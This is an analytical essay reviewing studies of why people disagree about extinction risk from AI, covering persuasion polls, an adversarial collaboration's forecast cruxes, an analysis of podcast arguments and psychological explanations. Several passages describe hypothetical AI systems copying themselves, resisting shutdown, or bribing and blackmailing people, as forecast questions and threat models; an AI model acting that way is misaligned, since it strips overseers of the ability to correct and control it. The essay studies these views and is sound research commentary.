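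Of all the arguments in the AI Impacts polls, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk, and it made people less worried for a sensible reason. Readers were told that experts put substantial credence on extinction, with 5 percent given as an example. The median reader had started at 11 percent, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering that estimate. People can overestimate or underestimate how likely experts think extinction is, and those who overestimate it should become less worried when they learn what experts believe.

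People who answered by clicking buttons marked with ranges gave substantially lower probabilities than those who used a slider or typed a number. Young suspects that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made a small answer seem acceptable. People with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of those changes weren't changes of mind.

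Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It was third worst at raising estimates, so the real arguments generally did a little better on that measure, but overall its results were similar to theirs. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate of the probability of disaster from 26 percent to zero.

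Given these results, people's own reports of being persuaded deserve little weight. *Effective AI Outreach* found that 79 percent of respondents said they felt more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of material. Those reports may be accurate, but most of Grace and Young's participants would probably also have given a polite answer if asked whether they had been persuaded.

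### Whole articles, and a control group

Longer material seems to have a larger effect. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study in which Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults one news article or video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, about five times the rise in the AI Impacts polls. However, Georgiadis worked for an organization that campaigns for awareness of the risk. Her study also had no control group, so the rise includes any change from answering the same question twice with an obvious hint in between.

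Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or, as a control group, none. They then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Of those who read the most frightening article, 9 percent chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Because the articles were assigned at random, prior interest can't explain the difference. This is better evidence that reading causes worry than anything from Harvard, although the dissertation tested many outcomes at once and Johanna asks readers to interpret it with caution.

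It is less clear that knowledge caused the increase in worry. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but the version that focused on the risks raised perceived risk most and the hopeful version least. The hopeful version did contain extra information about ways to reduce the danger, so readers may have been responding to that. But in Johanna's analysis, the frightening article raised perceived risk mainly by making readers afraid. This kind of worry also doesn't necessarily lead to action, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising people.

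Some facts about AI don't seem to alarm people much. In a March 2024 experiment described by UC Merced, researchers told randomly chosen groups that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave another group no date. People told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those told 2060. The experiment was about automation rather than extinction, and people may not have believed the date they were given.

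### Why newcomers move most

On other subjects, too, people who know little react more strongly to an explanation. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a short story, with an AI system's help, about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. In one story, cuts to science funding meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. Among people who had known little about science funding, writing a story raised support for that funding by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) compared with reading a ready-made one. It made almost no difference among people who had known more. A second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, showed the same tendency less consistently.

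A reasonable explanation for this is that some attendees already knew the arguments. Anyone who had read Soares's book had already taken its arguments into account, so a short version gave them no reason to change their mind. If so, the experts at Harvard kept their views because they heard nothing new, while the newcomers changed theirs for good reasons.

But newcomers also have the least settled views, and may follow any confident speaker. Having them hear a talk by LeCun would help test this. If they moved down by 12 points afterward, their rise after hearing Soares would be weak evidence that Soares's case is strong. The ideal study would randomly assign people to hear Soares, LeCun or both, and would first ask how familiar they were with the arguments.

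### How much knowledge could explain, and for how long

Even if every measured effect were real, teaching everyone the arguments would leave most of the disagreement. Before the event, the Harvard audience's average estimate was 34 points above that of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, a gap almost three times the largest average shift at the event. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest, which is evidence against the idea that researchers are calm because they don't know the arguments. Teaching also wouldn't settle the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun, who both know the arguments well.

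Polls over time give the account only mixed support. The Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group behind Georgiadis's study, has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share naming AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. Yet in YouGov's polls, concern about extinction from AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, even as the idea was spreading. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differ and people can hear of a danger without learning the case for it.

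The effects may also fade. Kestin and Soares surveyed people as the event ended, and Grace and Young asked for the second estimate minutes after the first. Otto acknowledges that Georgiadis didn't measure how long the rise lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, the 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4.

These studies were arguably a weak test of the knowledge account, because they gave people only an hour's talk or a paragraph to read on a screen. A term of serious study might have a much larger effect. A university could test this by offering a course on AI risk with too few places, choosing students by lottery, and asking all the applicants for their estimates of the risk six months after the course ended. The lottery would remove the problem of worried people choosing to study, at least among those who applied. To learn about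 people who would never apply, the university would have to pay them to attend.

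## The reasons people give: different forecasts and different ideas of how AI works

People who aren't worried about extinction from AI usually say that AI is too weak to be dangerous yet, that people will keep it under control, or that some other disaster will arrive first. If these forecasts are their real reasons, people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different things, and we don't need ignorance, bias or different values to explain the disagreement. Research on forecasters and podcast guests supports much of this account. But some of the disagreement seems to be about which side has to prove its case, which a forecast can't settle.

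### What the public says

In 2023, 31.2 percent of the Americans in the Rethink Priorities study disagreed with the extinction statement. Their two most common reasons were that other problems mattered more and that AI would not cause extinction. Of those who disagreed, 21.6 percent said that AI was not a threat yet, 8.8 percent said that people would stay in control of it, 8.8 percent mentioned its benefits, and 5 percent said it wasn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm. Only 2.9 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

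Most of these reasons are beliefs about what AI can or will do. "Other problems matter more" is harder to classify, because it can be a forecast or a value judgment. One respondent forecast that environmental change would wipe out humanity "way way sooner" than AI could begin to. Someone else might think AI and climate change are equally dangerous in the long run but care more about people who are already suffering. Among people who disagreed with the statement, younger ones gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3 versus 27.8 percent). The statement may have prompted this reason by naming pandemics and nuclear war.

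Those who said "not yet" often left out the rest of their reasoning, and Rethink Priorities noticed that many seemed to think no further explanation was necessary. One respondent complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. That is a reason not to worry now only if AI improves slowly, there is some warning before it becomes dangerous, and people can then put safeguards in place quickly.

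The forecast account also overlaps with the knowledge account. One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer running it. The question reflects a belief about how AI will behave, but the arguments in the previous section might change that belief.

### A list of objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence impossible to control, sorted sceptics' objections into six categories in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021).

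| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off; something else is more important |
| Technical | We can always turn it off; AI can be just a tool; AI has no body |
| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety research today |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be benevolent; let the smarter beings win |
| Biased | Most AI researchers aren't worried; it is better to keep the danger quiet |
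| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems; the problem is so easy that it will solve itself |

The public's reasons mostly belong in the first two rows. Technical objections are Yampolskiy's largest category, with 13 of the 35 objections he names, and nearly all of them are claims about what AI is or how it will behave. He calls "a superintelligence would be benevolent" an ethical objection, but it is a prediction. "Let the smarter beings win" does express a value, because someone who holds it could expect humanity to die out and not mind. None of the themes Rethink Priorities found resembles it.

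Yampolskiy responds to the objection that superintelligence is too far off to worry about by arguing that safety measures may take even longer to develop. If superintelligence is 50 years away, there is plenty of time if making it safe takes 10 years, but work should have started already if it takes 60. The objection therefore depends on forecasts of both when superintelligence will arrive and how long it will take to make it safe, although people usually state only the first.

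The list is a useful collection of arguments, but it can't show how common each one is. Yampolskiy is also a party to the dispute, and he compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change. When he classes objections as "biased", he judges the people making them rather than the objections themselves. Whether most AI researchers are worried is a factual question, and their opinion is some evidence about the risk, whatever the motives of the person citing it.

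### What a crux is

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20 percent chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. If that happens, she will put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 18 percent. If it doesn't, she will put it at 3 percent. Her estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, which gives 0.20 × 18 + 0.80 × 3 = 6 percent.

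Anna has an 80% chance of becoming 3 points less worried and a 20% chance of becoming 12 points more worried, so her expected change is zero (0.80 × 3 = 0.20 × 12). If she expected to become more worried on average, she ought to be more worried already.

Martin agrees with Anna about what the event would mean but gives it only a 2 percent chance, so his estimate is 0.02 × 18 + 0.98 × 3, or 3.3 percent. Because they disagree only about how likely the event is, they will agree about the risk by 2030 whether or not it happens. Sofia, like Anna, gives the event a 20 percent chance, but she wouldn't treat it as evidence about extinction, so her estimate would stay at 0.1 percent either way. Waiting until 2030 therefore won't bring her and Anna closer on average.

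### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree. The project ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, some of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about the project in 2025.

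The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and summarised each other's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both spent far longer than an evening at Harvard, so the project is a much better test of whether people who engage with the arguments come to agree.

Neither group's forecasts changed much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, and one of these three went from 60 to 30 percent partly for that reason. The arguments therefore probably had even less effect than the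 changes in the medians.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with a tiny population or economy for at least a million years, so a world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not count. Estimates would presumably be higher under a broader definition that included such outcomes.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side said. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that when the sceptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out that group's first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

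### Questions that would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them, at about ten minutes each, and spent around an hour on each of four. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions, all of which run to 2030. "Risk" is the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Because the figures are medians from different people, they don't average out as neatly as Anna's.

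| Will this happen by 2030? | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
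| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI reaches a set level of forecasting skill | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question in the top row reduced disagreement the most. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9 percent. The gap between them would grow to about 30 points if evaluators found these abilities, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. It would shrink to about 19 points if evaluators didn't find them. That outcome is more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about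 one point, or 5 percent.

If most disagreements were like Anna and Martin's, a good crux would remove far more than a twentieth of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years therefore don't explain much of the disagreement, at least when each question is considered separately. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would believe if several of these things happened together, and a combination might explain more.

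The groups differed over alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want, in the same way as Anna and Sofia. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution at 5 percent. Such a solution would have almost ended the concerned group's worry but made no difference to the median sceptic, who had never accepted the theoretical argument for worry. The sceptics were interested instead in evidence of AI seeking power or of new technologies that could kill everyone.

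Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would be good or bad news. When asked how a year of world economic growth above 15 percent by 2070 would affect their estimate of the risk, ten said it would raise it, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of producing it would soon be dangerous.

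### A difference of 405 years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

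Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

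The two groups expected similar amounts of trouble over a thousand years, but at different times. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that governments and firms would be slow to adopt powerful AI or might refuse to. They gave a median probability of 20.4 percent that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4 percent among the concerned. The concerned group expected that once AI matched human abilities, it would speed up AI research and soon surpass them. They also thought it could act without robots, through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

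The sceptics also argued that an AI system could have any number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. The concerned group replied that people would be in the way of most goals, because they control resources and might interfere. The groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics, so the dispute isn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

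These answers are the best evidence that people differ about AI risk because their forecasts differ. The two groups share many expectations but disagree about timing and about how AI will behave. The answers are also the hardest evidence to check, since nobody can yet check a forecast for 3023. Some of the agreement about the next thousand years comes from including outcomes much milder than extinction.

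### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, using transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into premises and conclusions. A third model compared their work and produced a final version.

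The models sorted the premises into five types: factual claims (such as "no large program has ever been free of bugs"), forecasts ("AI will soon write its own code"), causal claims ("competition makes companies careless"), value judgments ("human extinction would be terrible") and definitions ("intelligence means the ability to achieve goals"). When an argument depended on a premise the guest hadn't stated, the models added it.

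They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, making 9,182 pairs, and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of them. In the contradictory pairs, they looked for the premises that clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. For example, if two guests disagree about whether regulators will have time to react only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, their root disagreement is about the speed of progress.

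Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that AI will improve gradually and that countermeasures will keep up. In his view, if an AI system tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would mean writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

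Koçak and colleagues trace this disagreement to three questions. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. The second is a causal question about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, which the models classified as factual, is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery. Koçak and colleagues see no clash of values, because both men consider extinction unacceptable.

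| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the rest. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, while factual claims account for half as many as expected from their share of the premises. The optimists and pessimists on the podcast mostly accept each other's facts about AI but disagree about what will follow from them. Pessimists commonly argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for people. Optimists often replied that there is no credible route to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. This is close to the division Field found among experts between seeing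 AI as an agent and seeing it as a tool.

The categories are less clear-cut than the percentages make them look. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree on every past case of a threat and a countermeasure and still disagree about whether those cases are evidence about superintelligence. No historical record can settle that disagreement, so "factual" is a loose label for it. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them, but the percentages also depend on the models' later judgements about which premises conflict and why.

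### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Podcast guests are not typical of the public. Many are scientists or technologists who explain mechanisms for a living, and the interviewer asks them to do so. If the interviewer had spoken to the people who told Rethink Priorities that other problems mattered more, values might well have made up a larger share. Koçak and colleagues describe their speakers as experts or near-experts and don't claim the percentages apply to anyone else.

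The guests' reasons may also be rationalisations. A company head who wants to keep building AI may decide to do so first and find a causal argument afterwards. Koçak and colleagues say they study expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion, and make no claims about why guests argue as they do. That limit is fair, but it means the study can show only where arguments diverge. The forecast account also requires that those differences cause people to disagree.

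People may also leave out their values because they take them for granted. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises it found were unstated. The method can also find conflicts over values, which made up about a third of the disagreements in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that such apps reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this but said that real human contact was better. However, the models add a premise only when an argument needs it to be coherent, so the method won't find a motive that a guest's argument can do without.

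Their other reply is that the adversarial collaboration gave participants every chance to reveal hidden values and still pointed to forecasts and causes as the source of disagreement. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked for probabilities, so participants had little reason to discuss, for example, how much economic growth they would give up for safety. Rosenberg and colleagues are also less sure what explains the disagreement, and say that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

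### Who has to prove their case

Both groups in the collaboration accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people could go on living safely alongside machines much cleverer than themselves.

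The choice of starting point can produce a large gap between estimates. One person might reason that AI will cause extinction only if four things happen, each with a 20 percent chance given the ones before it. That makes the risk 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. Another might reason that humanity will survive only if four things go right, each with a 93 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance that all four do is about 75 percent, so the risk is about 25 percent. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and although the inputs are invented, the results roughly match the two groups' medians. One concerned participant called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". This is the argument missing from the sceptics' summary.

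Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about what this means. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because historical precedent did not support them. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people known for accurate predictions is strong evidence against the concerned group's argument. That is a reasonable point, but forecasters have mostly earned their reputations on questions that resolve within two years, so their record is much weaker evidence that they can predict what will happen by 2100.

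People can also disagree about how much evidence they need before acting, which depends partly on their values. Suppose that pausing AI development would remove the risk of catastrophe, and that Ben and Carla both put that risk at 5 percent. Ben thinks the harms of a pause, such as delayed medicines, would be a fiftieth as bad as the catastrophe, so he supports a pause if the risk is above 2 percent. Carla thinks they would be a tenth as bad, so she would support one only if the risk were above 10 percent. They can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about the pause, because they weigh present benefits and future lives differently. If Carla says on a podcast that the danger is too speculative, her objection will sound like a forecast even though it rests on her values.

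The word "conservative" can hide this difference. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a conservative accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as much. Similarly, a scientist can be cautious about AI by predicting modest effects, as the accountant would, or by wanting safeguards against a superintelligence that may never exist, as the engineer would.

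Differences in estimates can also matter less for policy than they seem to. One sceptic in the collaboration called a 1 percent risk high. Another said governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity the same way they would respond to a 25 percent chance.

### What has happened to the cruxes since 2023

Some of the questions from 2023 now have answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics. Neither the sceptics nor the concerned participants had thought either development likely, but both groups had said that these developments would barely change their estimates of the risk. Based on their 2023 answers, AI's forecasting skill would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.2 percent,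 and AI's solving new mathematics would make the median concerned participant slightly less worried.

The question in the top row of the table of cruxes would tell us more, but it runs until the end of 2030.

AI progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Sceptics who were calm because they expected slow progress should now be more worried, though the result needn't affect those who were calm because they think it would be hard for AI to kill everyone.

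Experts' estimates of AI risk depend partly on how fast they expect AI to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their estimates were five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. But large disagreements remain. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent, while Dario Amodei has given a figure of 25 percent for the next few decades. The two figures may not refer to the same outcome, but the gap is probably too large for differences in wording to explain fully.

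None of this shows whether individuals changed their minds as they had predicted, and the early evidence on that is discouraging. In 2023, the concerned participants often said that particular policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians had started paying attention. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent. After an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate. If people can't reliably say what would change their minds, the reasons they give for their current views may be unreliable too.

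A proper test would be to ask the same 22 people for new estimates in 2030 and compare those with the estimates they said they would give. AI forecasters may not be able to replace them, because Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to prove they can make conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another has happened.

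## Psychological explanations of dismissal and of alarm

Psychological explanations assume that people may be wrong about why they hold their views. They attribute calm about AI to a fear of death or a poor intuition for fast growth, and alarm to films or a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests, because the people who apply them to AI have mostly borrowed findings from research on other subjects, and some of those findings are in doubt.

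Trippenbach and colleagues propose that people struggle to take AI risk seriously because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge growth and feel no personal link to the danger. They add that science fiction makes an AI takeover look like entertainment. They call the psychology well established but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that it shapes attitudes to AI.

### Thoughts of death

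According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by investing in things that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a good name. A reminder of death should make them defend those things more fiercely.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the usual experiment. Some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die, while others write about dental pain or watching television. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone rates the author of an essay criticising the United States. The theory predicts that Americans who wrote about death will like the author less.

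For years the results looked strong. Treger and colleagues cite a review of 277 experiments with an average correlation of 0.35, a respectable size in social psychology. But in *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce a classic result from 1994, with or without help from its original authors. Treger and colleagues ran five studies meant to extend the theory, but the basic effect did not appear in any of them, and the pooled average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

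The largest review of terror management research so far, *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), covers between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It concludes that some of the studies probably detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. It advises anyone planning a new study to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier figure. *R.I.P Terror Management* (Replication Index, 2025) interprets the same data more harshly. It argues that, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, chance could account for every significant finding in the literature except perhaps 15 with unusually strong results. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) had already found that such corrections often eliminated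 a related effect.

The theory's claim that writing about death brings death to mind has held up. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,400 people in 11 countries write about death or dental pain, then fill in missing letters or make words from a set of letters. Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, such as "coffin" rather than "coffee" for "COFF_ _". Rife and colleagues didn't test whether people then become defensive, the part of the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on.

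Even if the theory were sound, it wouldn't clearly predict calm about AI, because it predicts that people will cling to what they already believe. A warning about extinction should make someone who already thinks technology companies are reckless more convinced of it, so the warning would divide people rather than reassure them.

Thinking about human extinction may also affect people differently from thinking about their own death. In one of Treger and colleagues' studies, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family, so Treger and colleagues combined the three groups. In an additional analysis that adjusted for age, people who wrote about the end of the world judged the essay's author, a critic of America, more harshly than people who wrote about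 their own death. But the p-value was 0.045, and with so many analyses, such a result could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the world was likely to end.

If people dismiss extinction from AI because they can't bear to think about death, they should also dismiss extinction from nuclear weapons, yet 66 percent of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about it. Death avoidance might lower concern about every catastrophe, but it can't explain why people take some more seriously than AI.

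The experiments on reading about AI risk also count against the theory. If it were right, blunter talk of extinction should lead to more dismissal, but the most frightening of Johanna's three articles raised perceived risk the most, and extinction headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's participants think AI more capable of causing extinction. One good reply in the theory's defense is that researchers paid these people to read, while someone who avoids thoughts of death would normally never open the article. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice of articles and recording who skips the one about extinction, and whether they also skip one about nuclear war.

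### Fast growth

In the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, business professor Nathan Meikle illustrates the bias with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. The release puts the value of the pennies at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much, and the error seems to reflect the same bias.

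The general finding that people underestimate exponential growth is solid. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, traces it to experiments published in 1975 and notes that it holds for forecasts of both pollution and retirement savings, whether the numbers appear in a table, a graph or a story. People make this mistake partly because such growth looks harmless for a long time. If one person has a disease on day 1 and the number infected doubles every day, less than 1 percent of the world has it on day 27, but everyone has it by day 34.

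This is also the barrier that has been tested most directly on AI. Meikle and Bryan Bonner ran two experiments on several hundred Americans and found that the bias led them to underestimate AI's capabilities. Participants also tended to reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves. Meikle attributes this to wishful thinking. Most people don't want machines to be cleverer than they are, so they conclude that it won't happen, much as someone with a 40 percent chance of cancer might put it at 20. If that is right, correcting people's arithmetic wouldn't be enough to change their expectations.

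But the press release does not cover belief in extinction, and underestimating AI's progress does not necessarily make someone calm about it. A sceptic can do the arithmetic correctly and still expect progress to slow, as the spread of the disease must when it runs out of people to infect. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress. The bias would produce that result, but so would simply expecting the world to change slowly.

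Most of these explanations also rely on weaknesses that everyone or nearly everyone shares, which can't explain why Bengio is worried and LeCun isn't. Trippenbach and colleagues call the avoidance of death universal and the misjudgement of growth almost universal, and they cite research in which even highly educated people who knew about the growth bias fell for it. To explain a difference between people, a barrier has to be stronger in some than in others. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people in AI safety may be unusually able to face messages about death, while much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of it, but they leave this for others to investigate.

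### What has no link to oneself

The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. For example, someone with an allergy remembers a list of its symptoms better than someone without it. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this from memory to engagement and action. They argue that people can't connect warnings about an AI takeover with their own lives because nobody has lived through one, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child.

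That extension is plausible, but remembering a danger, believing in it and acting on it are different things. The story-writing experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggests that a personal link can change opinions about policy, but it wasn't about AI and didn't measure how likely participants thought a disaster was.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their explanation, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved the American public although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many still remembered the Second World War. That is true, but few Americans had ever been in a bombed city. If pictures and other people's memories count as a personal link, it is hard to name a successful warning that lacked one, so the explanation no longer rules anything out.

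### Science fiction

Almost everyone has seen an AI takeover in a film. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that films such as *The Terminator* help people picture a loss of control, but they think the heroes and killer robots give audiences the impression that the danger isn't serious. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, adds in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that stories train people to expect a happy ending, in which the machine makes a foolish mistake and the hero outwits it.

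One reader of the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* ("x-risks" are existential risks) found the arguments for danger convincing and had no coherent reply to them, "but the conclusion just sounded silly". So the reader fell back on the thought that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead. This reader and several acquaintances now avoid film imagery when they talk about AI.

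Unlike the other barriers, this one isn't based on a named effect that psychologists have measured many times, and one person's recollection can't show how common the experience is. In the Rethink Priorities study, only 2.9 percent of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement dismissed the idea as science fiction. That figure may be too low, because people who find an idea silly would probably rather give a more respectable reason.

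### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the warnings most likely to get people to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

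Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well and varied least in their scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly persuasive. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. The mental health score was low almost entirely because of one message, about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real.

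Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group. But in their detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show that talk of extinction fails to move people. Suppose that 40 percent of people would sign a petition after a message about jobs and 35 percent after one about extinction, with the other themes in between. Extinction would rank last, but 35 percent would still be a very good result for a campaign. The study also recorded only what participants said they found compelling, not whether they acted on it.

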